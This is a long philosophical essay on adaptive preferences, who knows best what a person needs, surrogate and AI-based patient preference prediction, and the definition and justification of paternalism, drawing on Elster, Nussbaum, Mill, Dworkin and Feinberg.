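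To tell these cases apart, we have to look at what people get from satisfying the want. John Maynard Keynes, whom Galbraith quotes, thought that the desire to keep ahead of other people may be insatiable, because it rises with the general level. A large car bought to outdo the neighbours no longer does so when they buy one too, but a novel is just as good if they have all read it. Hayek thought people exaggerated the importance of such rivalry. He did recall Europeans whose learned want for a respectable appearance led them to go short of food they needed, and he observed that this didn't make food unimportant.

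Social origin alone therefore can't discredit a want. Suppose Daniel tells Ruth that she spends money on the theatre only because her mother used to take her. He may be right, but her mother may also have taught her to read, to wash and to pay her debts, and those habits are no worse for having been taught. Buying the tickets would be a mistake if it left Ruth unable to pay her rent, wherever her taste for theatre came from.

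### The fox and the grapes

Advertising adds wants, but deprivation can remove them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference a person forms because better options are out of reach.

In the book's title chapter, he uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By their measure, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

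Richard Holton points out in a preface to the 2016 edition that the fable doesn't quite fit the idea. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and better information would correct him. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake, and learning how they taste might not bring the want back.

Elster doesn't object to every adjustment. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, an example of what he calls character planning. The fox's wants, by contrast, changed without his noticing, through what Elster calls a drive.

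A change in preference isn't obviously bad just because the person fails to notice it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, observes that people rarely set out to make themselves hungry or tired, yet there is nothing wrong with wanting food or sleep. Colburn suggests instead that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person is *necessarily* unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he realized that he called them sour because he couldn't reach them, whereas a hungry person can know exactly why she wants food and still want it.

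This suggests testing a want by telling people how they came by it and seeing whether they keep it. Asking whether they approve of the want is less reliable. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wishes, and she unknowingly suppresses this one. Her disapproval of the wish seems to owe more to her upbringing than the wish itself does.

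The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Elster is too critical of unplanned changes in what people want. Children who want to fly like birds grow out of it. Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people who dream of basketball stardom find that they are too short or too slow. People are probably better off letting such dreams go, even if they never decided to.

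She contrasts them with people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. She argues that the cases differ because people have a right to equality, while nobody has a right to be a basketball star. This is a judgment about what each person stopped wanting or never came to want, and the psychological process might be the same in both cases.

### People who report contentment

The fox once wanted the grapes, but the economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have gone without something for so long that they have never thought of it as something they could want.

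Nussbaum reports a survey that Sen used as evidence. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta in 1944, just after a terrible famine in Bengal. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of health care and food. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen regarded as the more subjective description. He concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation reduces the dissatisfaction people report, and that utilitarians who add up satisfaction treat the distorted figure as accurate.

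The survey is good evidence that people's reports of their own health can be unreliable. It doesn't show that the widows preferred to be ill, or that any of them would have turned down a doctor. The widowers' discontent may also explain part of the gap. Nussbaum remarks that people who are used to being pampered can feel unusually discontented when the person who pampered them is gone.

Her own best example comes from a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government "consciousness-raising" programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way to live, and did not consider their surroundings unhealthy or themselves malnourished.

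By the time Nussbaum met them, they were much less content. They were protesting to the local government and asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They kept flies off their food and washed more often. When asked about the biggest change the programme had made, they immediately answered, almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

Nussbaum thinks a government that only adds up existing preferences would have had to conclude that these women didn't need clean water, because they weren't asking for it. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that their opinions don't matter at all. She starts from a list of capabilities she thinks every person should have, but she also thinks it matters that the women were happy with the changes and would not choose to go back.

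### Bargains between bad options

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) discusses the same women's stories and denies that anything was wrong with their preferences. Baber holds that preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it, given the relevant information. On this view, people can prefer something they don't long for or have never heard of. They can also choose something dreadful because they think the alternative is worse.

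Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum met, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber sets out her preferences like this, from best to worst:

1. A home and basic necessities, without beatings.
2. A home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings.
3. No beatings, but no home or basic necessities.

Vasanti stayed because she believed that only the second and third were available. When her own family took her back, contrary to custom, she got the first. She had been wrong about her options, but she had never wanted the beatings.

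Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work, and she didn't complain. Baber thinks she knew she couldn't get a better job and sensibly spared herself the frustration of wishing for one. To Nussbaum, Jayamma seemed to have no sense of being wronged. Baber finds this highly speculative and says Nussbaum never discussed such ideas with Jayamma. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a harsher tradeoff, in which a mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter because she can't feed her. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good. Her motives may be blameless, but her daughter will suffer much of the harm.

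Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. In 1973, robbers held several employees hostage in a Stockholm bank vault. The hostages became attached to their captors, and one begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. She later said that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way." Unlike Vasanti, the hostages didn't take the chance to get away. Baber thinks this sort of change is rare among poor women, as it is among everyone else.

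Baber's account works very well for Vasanti, and Nussbaum herself says that Vasanti always thought her treatment bad. It works less well for the women in Andhra Pradesh. Baber says they would never have told anyone that they enjoyed malnutrition and disliked clean water, which is surely true, but they may have had no view about it. Baber can say that they preferred clean water all along only because this definition counts what they would have chosen with more information as what they already preferred. That makes it an informed-desire theory, which explains why clean water would be good for them but not their state of mind before the programme came.

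Surveys about wife-beating raise the same difficulty. Baber cites figures showing that the share of Nigerian women who thought it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many respondents were describing the local rules, and that some later learned that people elsewhere live by different ones. This could explain part of the fall. But interviewers in the international survey Baber discusses asked women for their own opinion, and Baber has no direct evidence of how the women understood the question. Some may have approved of the rule and later changed their minds.

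People also object to the term "adaptive preference" because it seems to cast doubt on the rationality of women who already get little respect. The philosopher Jessica Begon argues that these critics confuse two uses of the term. One can doubt that Jayamma's silence shows what wage she is owed without finding fault with her reasoning.

### Asking the people concerned

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences while treating the people it describes as reasonable. According to a review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and "we believe" the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She avoids saying that the bad conditions caused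 the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

She keeps her idea of flourishing intentionally vague and wants outsiders to fill in the details by deliberating with the people concerned. On their own, outsiders can easily mistake a choice among bad options for what someone wants overall. They can also miss trade-offs. A woman may risk HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose both her income and her physical safety if she angered him. Outsiders would be wrong to infer that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. They may even see deprivation where people are flourishing in an unfamiliar way.

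Talking to the woman is an obvious way to discover such things, and it is better than guessing her state of mind. But the last part of the definition refers to what *we* believe she might be persuaded of, and an overconfident aid worker could believe almost anything. Deliberation corrects this only if he is prepared to find out that he was wrong. Khader also admits that some people may not want to flourish, and regards these as the difficult cases for her theory.

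The reviewer asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the person has merely chosen sensibly under bad conditions. Khader herself would change the conditions in such cases and leave the preference alone. It seems clearer to keep the term "adaptive" for the preferences of people who would turn down something better even if they could have it, or who have never come to see it as better.

### Three tests on one case

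The case of the women in Andhra Pradesh is a good test of three grounds for discounting a want: where it came from, what is wanted, and whether the want lasts when people have better options.

The women had accepted their water supply because they had never known another. Their later demand for clean water came from a government programme that set out to change their attitudes, and they then took that demand to the government. Galbraith might have recognized this as a want created by the process of satisfying it. If a suspicious origin were enough reason to discount an attitude, we would have to discount both, and perhaps the demand for clean water more than the earlier acceptance.

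Colburn's version of the test handles this case better. The women could learn exactly how the officials had persuaded them and still want clean water. They might have found it harder to keep accepting the old supply once they saw that they accepted it only out of habit. Even this depends on their thinking clean water worth having.

The content of the want gives a quicker answer. People who are severely malnourished and have no safe water are coming to harm by any reasonable standard, and we can say so without knowing how their desires formed. Nussbaum mentions that the women hadn't minded having no electricity, teachers or buses, and it is harder to say which of these a decent life requires. They also named cleanliness as the biggest change, while an outsider with a list of needs would probably have named food or water.

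When their options widened, the women took up the improvements and had no wish to go back. This is strong evidence that they had no settled preference for their old conditions, on either Nussbaum's or Baber's explanation of their earlier silence. But checking whether a preference lasts once people have other options can mislead in other cases. The Stockholm hostages remained attached to their captors even when they had the chance of rescue, and that doesn't show the attachment was good for them.

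People can also lose good wants when somebody shows them an alternative. Nussbaum discusses videos made by members of SEWA, an organization of self-employed women in India. Poor women who watched others like themselves doing health work came to think they could do it too. But women could also have learned from videos to stay hidden in the house, and we wouldn't say this had corrected their preferences. We approve of the change SEWA's videos made because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good. The third test therefore depends partly on the second.

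It also can't be carried out until somebody has widened the options. This is usually easy to recommend for clean water, because a village can install a tap and keep its old well. If a woman keeps using the well, someone should check how far away the tap is and how often it runs dry before deciding that something is wrong with what she wants.

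## Who is better placed to know what a person needs

A woman who keeps using an old well instead of a tap knows how far away the tap is and how her back feels after carrying water. An engineer who has tested both supplies knows which one will make her children ill. Each knows something about the woman's needs that the other doesn't. A person can have a need without knowing about it, so the fact that the need is hers doesn't mean she knows best, though people often assume it does.

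### Can anyone feel a need?

Some philosophers hold that people feel their needs as they feel pain, without having to work them out. If that were so, each person would be the obvious authority on their own needs, but McLeod argues that nobody ever feels a need.

Al is on a long country walk when he sees a pub and says, "I need a drink." He is probably right, but what he feels is thirst, and a medicine that causes thirst could make him feel exactly the same when he didn't need a drink. Someone with a stomach injury may be short of water and have a strong urge to drink, yet need to avoid drinking. A person can also need something without feeling any need for it, as when an undiagnosed diabetic needs insulin.

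According to McLeod, if Al feels pain, it follows that he is in pain, but if he feels thirsty, it doesn't follow that he needs a drink. His thirst is still good evidence that he needs one, unless he knows of another explanation, such as medicine that causes thirst.

On this account, people identify needs much as doctors diagnose illnesses, by reasoning from signs. Some signs are more informative than others. Thirst at least suggests a need for a drink, but Al can infer from a recurrent pain in his knee only that something is wrong, not whether he needs painkillers, exercises or surgery.

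To infer a need from a sign, somebody also has to know what generally happens to people, or plants, in that condition. Gardeners see that roses wither without water, and the best explanation is that roses can't flourish without it. Bea, another of McLeod's characters, knows without reasoning about it that she needs oxygen as soon as she feels short of breath, but only because she, or a doctor who advised her, once worked out what her breathlessness meant.

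One writer whom McLeod quotes holds that a person growing faint from lack of oxygen feels the need for oxygen, even without recognizing what it is. McLeod replies that to need something is to be unable to get on without it, and that no sensation can reveal this. Even if the faintness counts as a felt need, a person who feels a need without knowing what it is can't claim to be an authority on it.

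If McLeod is right, people can need something without knowing it, but they still have much of the evidence about what they need. Al's doctor can't find out about his headaches unless Al mentions them. That is a good reason to take Al's word outside the pub, but a much weaker one when the question is about his kidneys.

### What survives of Mill's argument

The best-known case for trusting people's judgment of their own lives is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can, and that nobody else cares as much how their life goes. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and they may misapply even true ones because they see each case only from the outside. This argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling a need.

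McLeod's account helps to show where this argument is strong, because knowing what someone needs takes both a generalization and some facts about the person. Mill is mostly right that people know the facts about themselves best. Daniel may know that people who run short every month usually need a budget, but he can misapply this to Ruth if he hasn't heard about the vet's bill. Ruth, though, won't learn the generalizations just from knowing her own life. And others can know some facts about her better than she does, since a nurse can find something with a blood test that Ruth might not notice for years.

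Caring most about one's own life gives a person a motive to find things out and to notice when a remedy isn't working, but it doesn't replace information. Parents can care deeply about a child and still not know that the child is short of zinc. Caring can even stop a person from finding things out. A man who is terrified of cancer has every reason to ask about a lump, but his fear may make him put it off for months.

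Mill himself made exceptions. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he held that people without education are poor judges of its value. He also excluded irrevocable decisions about what will be best for oneself in the distant future, because he thought we should presume in favour of a person's own judgment only when it rests on experience, especially present experience. On Mill's view, then, we have strong reason to believe Ruth when she says her flat is too cold tonight, but less reason to believe her if she says she could never be happy in another town.

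### Predicting one's own satisfaction

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have studied judgments of this last kind. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had failed to get tenure reported being about as happy as those who had succeeded. Gilbert and Wilson argued that people overlook how readily they will adjust to bad news.

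Later research has made this result look less sweeping. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that much of the apparent error came from how researchers asked their questions. A student who predicts how unhappy a bad grade will make her probably thinks about how she will feel about the grade. If researchers later ask how happy she is in general, she may think about her weekend instead. When the two questions matched, people's predictions were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this ambiguity still found that people overestimate the impact of events.

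In a 2019 study, Lench, Levine and colleagues tested students who were about to receive exam grades and Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted fairly well how intensely they would feel about the event, but they were worse at predicting how often they would feel that way or how the event would affect their general mood.

This matters for claims of need because they usually concern how life will go for some time. A man who says he needs a certain job may be right about how much it would hurt to think of losing it, but wrong about how often he would think of it a year later. Colton's definition compares whole periods of a life, so a mistake about how often he would have the thought is more serious than a mistake about how much it would hurt.

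An outsider can sometimes correct such forecasts. In a speed-dating experiment that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, some women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a man from his photograph and profile. Others learned only how much a previous woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. The previous woman could help because she had been on the date, even though she had no special knowledge of anyone else's tastes. If this carries over to larger choices, a patient who wonders about life after an operation might learn more from a former patient than from her own imagination or her surgeon's.

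### Wanting a treatment without knowing the odds

People can also be wrong about much simpler facts. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed survey answers from 1,469 adults in Switzerland aged 58 and over. Of these, 65.2 per cent said they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The survey also asked how likely a 70-year-old who receives resuscitation outside hospital, such as at home, is to survive until discharge from hospital. The true figure is below 8 per cent, but only 9.3 per cent chose the lowest available answer, 0 to 25 per cent.

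Those who chose it were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for differences in age, health, education and several other things. This doesn't prove that knowing the odds changed their minds, since people who dislike aggressive treatment may also read more about it. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most patients declined resuscitation after researchers told them the odds. The Swiss survey may have exaggerated how many people want resuscitation, because it offered no alternative such as comfort care.

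Many of these people are probably like Lonnie with his milk. They know they want to live, but they are wrong about how likely the treatment is to keep them alive.

### Relatives and doctors

Lonnie's friends could correct him about milk, but it is harder to tell what someone else would choose when the facts don't settle the matter. Hospitals face this problem when a patient can't speak, and they often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. The legal rules for this vary from place to place.

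*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other chosen representatives predict what treatment a patient would want. Researchers gave hypothetical medical scenarios to patients who could still answer for themselves, and asked the representatives to predict their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, the predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Representatives were no more accurate when the patient had picked them or had already discussed treatment with them.

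The last finding is the most surprising, since talking seems the obvious remedy. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, such conversations appeared only to make representatives less likely to say they didn't know. That would leave them more confident but no more accurate. Perhaps the couples had talked in general terms about not wanting to suffer, while the scenarios were about feeding tubes.

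It is hard to say how bad 68 per cent is, because the overall figure alone can't show how much the relatives knew. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes representatives as no more reliable than chance. Chance can produce 68 per cent agreement, even though a coin toss between two answers would be right only half the time. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients would accept a treatment, and that 80 per cent of relatives predict acceptance without knowing anything about the individual patient. Both will say yes in 64 per cent of cases and no in 4 per cent, so they will agree 68 per cent of the time by luck.

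Perfect accuracy isn't a fair standard either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research which found that most people kept the same preferences about care at the end of life, but about 30 per cent changed theirs in ways that were hard to foresee. A wife who correctly remembers what her husband said two years ago may be wrong about what he would say today, and he might not have predicted it correctly himself.

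Doctors have had similar difficulties. *Substituted judgment* compared chronically ill elderly patients' decisions about resuscitation with their doctors' and close relatives' predictions, both for the patients' current health and for progressive dementia. Although 90 per cent of the patients expected their doctors to represent their wishes accurately and 87 per cent expected their families to, neither group could. Patients who want others to decide for them may therefore be relying on knowledge those people don't have.

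Doctors can misjudge what patients care about even when the patients are awake and able to tell them. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn call this "silent misdiagnosis". Their 2012 paper, *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis*, reports that doctors believed 71 per cent of women with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 per cent of the patients did. A surgeon with this belief could describe mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery correctly, quote the right survival rates, and still recommend the wrong operation for her patient.

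### Giving other people one's own tastes

People misjudge what others need partly because they fill the gaps in what they know about others with what they know about themselves. In several studies of medical decisions, what relatives would want for themselves predicted their choices for a patient better than what the patient wanted.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, examined this in a laboratory, where they could rule out other explanations. They gave 303 participants in Cologne control over which payments a later participant, the chooser, could pick. Each menu had three options, and taking more money today meant getting less in total. For example, in one menu the participants removed options at these rates:

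| Paid today | Paid in six months | Participants who removed the option |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

The participants gained nothing by restricting anyone. They could warn the chooser against an option without removing it, by writing a message or marking the option as inadvisable. Most of those who removed options thought they were helping, or at least doing no harm. Over the main set of menus, 38.3 per cent of participants never removed anything.

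Ambuehl and colleagues had measured the participants' own patience online several days earlier. Among participants who restricted others, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did (the largest possible difference was €5). The pattern also appeared when every participant had to pick a single option for the chooser. Those who had never restricted anybody projected their own patience onto choosers about as much as the rest did.

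If Daniel knows nothing about a stranger except that she is human, his own dislike of cold flats is some evidence that she dislikes them too. But the participants relied too much on their own preferences when predicting other people's. Among those who restricted others, the least patient expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. They were all predicting the choices of the same group, so they couldn't all be right. As a result, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter.

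The participants were stricter with choosers who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than with those who were content to be impatient. This suggests that better information might solve the problem. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested how far it would.

In Grossmann's study, choosers had to pick between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average. Other participants could either let them choose or impose one of the options. They intervened over 60 per cent less often when choosers knew the odds of the lottery than when choosers knew nothing. In one version, Grossmann told the interveners exactly what the chooser would have picked with full information. No doctor or relative ever gets such a reliable report from a person's Lonnie-Plus. The interveners used this information, but the data were consistent with their giving equal weight to their own preference.

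Grossmann describes their behaviour with a simple model. Suppose an intervener scores each option by combining her own preference, with weight φ, and the chooser's, with weight 1 − φ:

*score = φ × (1 if she prefers the option, otherwise 0) + (1 − φ) × (1 if the chooser prefers it, otherwise 0)*

Grossmann estimated φ at about one third. If she prefers the safe €15 and knows that the chooser prefers the lottery, the lottery still wins by two thirds to one third. If she is unsure, her own taste matters more. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the chooser's preferring the lottery. The lottery's expected score is then 2*p*/3 and the safe option's is 1 − 2*p*/3, so on this model she will choose the lottery only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that the chooser prefers it.

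Interveners were also more willing to impose the safe option than the lottery. When the intervener and the chooser both preferred the safe option, interveners imposed it 79.6 per cent of the time. When both preferred the lottery, interveners imposed it only 52.2 per cent of the time, so in nearly half of these cases the chooser got something neither would have picked. Grossmann suggests that interveners may want to avoid regret on someone else's behalf. A relative who will have to live with the decision could easily feel the same way, though a laboratory choice over a few euros is weak evidence about what happens in a hospital.

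### Computer predictions of what patients would choose

Because relatives predict so poorly, some ethicists have proposed using software instead. A patient preference predictor uses what similar people have said to estimate what a patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first one trained with machine learning. The predictor used data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey programme that Meier and colleagues used, and predicted whether each person would want resuscitation.

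The researchers built one version from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in medical records, and one that added more about the person's preferences. All three did better than the people's own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. That is less impressive if the share of people who wanted resuscitation was similar to the 65.2 per cent in Meier's sample, because always answering yes would then be right about 65 per cent of the time.

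In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

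GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. A more basic limitation is that the accuracy of about 70 per cent came from data in which patients had much the same preferences, as *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* points out. A model could do well on such data by learning what patients usually want. To improve on a good doctor, it would have to recognize when a patient wants something else.

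*Personalised* predictors are supposed to do this. The philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed fine-tuning a language model on what a particular patient has written, including social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, which criticizes the proposal, describes it as a response to the worry that a decision about one person shouldn't rest on correlations with age or race. Answering that worry wouldn't show that personal data makes the predictions more accurate, and what people post online may be weak evidence of whether they would want a ventilator.

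In four workshops, Quek, Mehta and Choo (2025) let 15 participants teach a prototype called ACPAgent to represent them in planning future medical care. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, the participants worked through five scenarios, including a treatable infection, a terminal illness and a family conflict, and committed to their own choice each time before seeing the agent's. They agreed with the agent in 86.7 per cent of decisions, which would be 65 out of 75.

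This test is too small to compare with the others, and the participants could correct the agent between rounds. Their objections are more informative than the percentage. They concerned guilt towards their families, whether they could afford treatment, and the real odds of recovery. An outsider could look up the odds, but a proxy has to learn from the person how much guilt they can bear, or how much of the family's savings a few more months are worth.

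### Do the predictors predict wants or needs?

The existing tests measure whether the software gives the answer that the person gave, or would give, so they test how well it predicts wants. In a BMJ blog post, the developers of one resuscitation tool ask whether they should train it to predict the instruction a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted to have. The two can differ if nobody explained the form to the patient.

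The Swiss data show why this matters. Suppose a man of seventy says yes to resuscitation because he thinks he would have a 60 per cent chance of survival. Software that predicts a yes is right about his answer. But if he would say no after learning that the true chance is below 8 per cent, the same prediction is wrong about his informed desire. Making the software better at predicting what patients say could make it worse at predicting what they would want if informed, because it would learn to reproduce mistakes like his.

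Researchers could train a predictor on the answers of people who had heard the odds, which would bring it closer to predicting informed desires. Some have suggested predicting how patients would rate their quality of life after a treatment, which is closer still to the harm and benefit that most accounts of need refer to. But even a perfect forecast of those ratings wouldn't show whether a patient needs the treatment until somebody had decided how good a life has to be. If his heart stops, he needs resuscitation to have any chance of surviving, whatever he answered in the survey. His answer is important because other people may have to respect it, but it isn't a medical opinion about his heart.

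*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the personalised tools partly on the ground that many of these decisions have no single best medical answer. If one treatment were clearly best, it argues, doctors could simply use it, but when treatments trade one good against another, the choice depends on how the patient would weigh them. This seems right, and it means the tools aren't needed for questions like whether Lonnie would want to be less dehydrated.

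### Causes and priorities

Most claims of need combine something an outsider is likely to know with something the person is likely to know. Whether the man of seventy with the worn hip needs the operation depends partly on what will happen to the joint without surgery, how often the surgery helps, and how often it goes wrong. A surgeon knows this from hundreds of other hips. The man can't predict from his pain what the joint will be like in five years.

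Someone also has to know how much having to give up his allotment would matter to him, and whether he would accept a small risk of dying to keep it. The man knows this better than anyone, though not perfectly. He may overestimate how miserable he would be without the allotment, and he may change his mind. But the surgeon has no independent way to measure what it is worth to him. She has to rely on what he says and does, or on people who know him well, and the research shows that relatives and doctors often guess wrong.

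The division between what experts know and what patients know isn't strict. Someone who has had diabetes for thirty years may know more about how her own body responds to insulin than a newly qualified doctor. The man with the hip knows that his bathroom is up a steep flight of stairs, which affects how well he will recover. People are also sometimes asked to weigh conditions they have never experienced, such as life on a ventilator, and those who have lived with them can describe what they are like.

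It matters which kind of knowledge is missing, because some kinds are easier to pass on. When researchers told patients the odds of surviving resuscitation, most declined it. When patients talked to their relatives about treatment, the relatives got no better at predicting what the patients would want. So when the surgeon and the man each know something the other doesn't, it is usually more reliable for her to tell him about hips and let him weigh the options than for him to tell her about his allotment and let her weigh them.

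## When knowing better gives a right to decide

Suppose the surgeon has told the man with the worn hip everything she knows, and he still refuses the operation. Suppose also that he needs it by a standard he accepts, and that his reasons for refusing are poor. Almost nobody thinks she may now sedate him and operate. Yet many people who would defend his right to refuse also support laws that make drivers wear seatbelts, although a driver who won't wear one may be making a similar mistake. Being right about what a person needs can't be enough to give someone else the right to decide for them, but it is hard to say what else is required.

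### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that one person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, when three conditions hold:

1. What X does, or fails to do, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that this will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

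Daniel meets all three conditions if he takes Ruth's bank card to stop her overspending. He doesn't meet the second if she asked him to look after it, or the third if he takes it because she owes him money. Acting without consent is broader than acting against someone's will, since Y may have no idea what X is doing.

The condition about liberty is the hardest to apply. Dworkin wonders about a wife who hides her own sleeping pills because her husband might use them to kill himself. Daniel's refusal to lend Ruth £600 is a similar case. In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Begon retells an example from the political philosopher Jonathan Quong, who imagines refusing a friend £50 for fear that the friend will spend it on heroin. The money is Quong's and he takes nothing from his friend, but he still counts the refusal as paternalistic because of the reason for it.

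Defining paternalism by the reasons for an act also raises problems, because an act can have several. Grill (2012) points out in *Paternalism* that a ban on drunk driving protects both the drunk driver and other road users. Some philosophers therefore call reasons, rather than actions, paternalistic. They can then support the ban while denying that the driver's own good is a proper reason for it.

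### The bridge and the motorcycle

In Dworkin's version of Mill's damaged bridge, the person about to cross speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, even to die, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to keep holding him back.

Weak paternalism interferes only when a person is mistaken about how to achieve his own ends, while strong paternalism may also override the ends themselves. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother with a seatbelt, he has chosen a bad means to his own end, and a weak paternalist would make him wear one. Only a strong paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair to greater safety, because she would have to judge his priorities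 wrong. A weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps out of a window thinking he will float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

Paternalism can be hard without being strong. If the driver knows the risks and nobody is pressuring him, making him buckle up is hard paternalism because it overrides a voluntary choice, but it isn't strong because it still serves his own priorities. Some writers call this "soft" because it serves the person's own goals, so two people who both say they accept soft paternalism may disagree about requiring seatbelts.

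### Why not interfere?

Interference often does more harm than good, even when the outsider is right about the need. If the surgeon operated on the man against his will, he might refuse to do the exercises he needs to recover. Laws can also do harm, for example when the punishment for a harmful habit hurts people more than the habit does. Mill also argues that people usually know their own affairs best. But Dworkin notes that this argument gives us no reason to hold back in exceptional cases where we can tell that interfering does more good than harm.

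Other opponents of paternalism say that deciding for oneself is part of what makes a life good. Mill thought that a man's way of arranging his existence was best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it was best in itself. If Mill was right, someone steered into better health and bigger savings might still be worse off than if he had made his own choices. But deciding for oneself would then be only one good among several, and a small loss of it could be outweighed by a large gain in another. A driver who has to wear a seatbelt, for example, loses little control over her life. Sometimes the value of autonomy is even a reason to interfere. Mill argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all their later choices.

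The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects to paternalism because it is insulting. On her account, as Begon summarizes it, A treats B paternalistically when A substitutes her own judgment or will for B's, believing hers to be better, in a matter that is B's to control. A person can do this without force, for example by refusing to help a neighbour put up shelves so that the neighbour will have to learn carpentry. It can also happen when both people agree about what is good for the person. If a man agrees that he should give up smoking, he can still object when a friend hides his cigarettes, because she trusts his judgment but not his willpower. Shiffrin even counts it as paternalistic to interrupt someone's question at a conference to phrase it better, though few philosophers agree with her about this.

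Quong considers only cases in which the paternalist is trying to benefit the person. He thinks the paternalist acts on a low opinion of the person's ability to reason, control himself or manage his emotions, even when he has the relevant information. She trusts these abilities in herself but treats another adult as if he lacked them, which gives him an inferior status. Telling Lonnie about the milk doesn't insult him in this way, because anyone could be unaware of what it would do.

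The philosopher Peter de Marneffe doubts there is any special insult here. Governments replace drivers' judgment with their own whenever they set a speed limit. A seatbelt law may imply only that people make mistakes, which is true of legislators too. David Enoch has a better account of what goes wrong. If Ruth has overspent for eleven months running, Daniel doesn't insult her by expecting her to do it again, and she may expect it herself. Enoch holds that the wrong is in *acting* on such a belief. Her autonomy gives Daniel a reason to disregard his prediction when he decides whether to interfere. This fits the case well if the decision is Ruth's, but we still need a way to tell which decisions are hers.

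### Choices that are not voluntary enough

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to supply one in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg thought the criminal law may stop competent adults from harming themselves only when their choices are not voluntary enough. He based this on personal sovereignty, since the life that someone endangers by rashness "belongs to him and to no one else". According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), he thought of this sovereignty as all or nothing, so the size of the harm and the mildness of the coercion make no difference. But he applied the rule only to criminal law and had no objection to a cigarette tax meant partly to discourage smoking.

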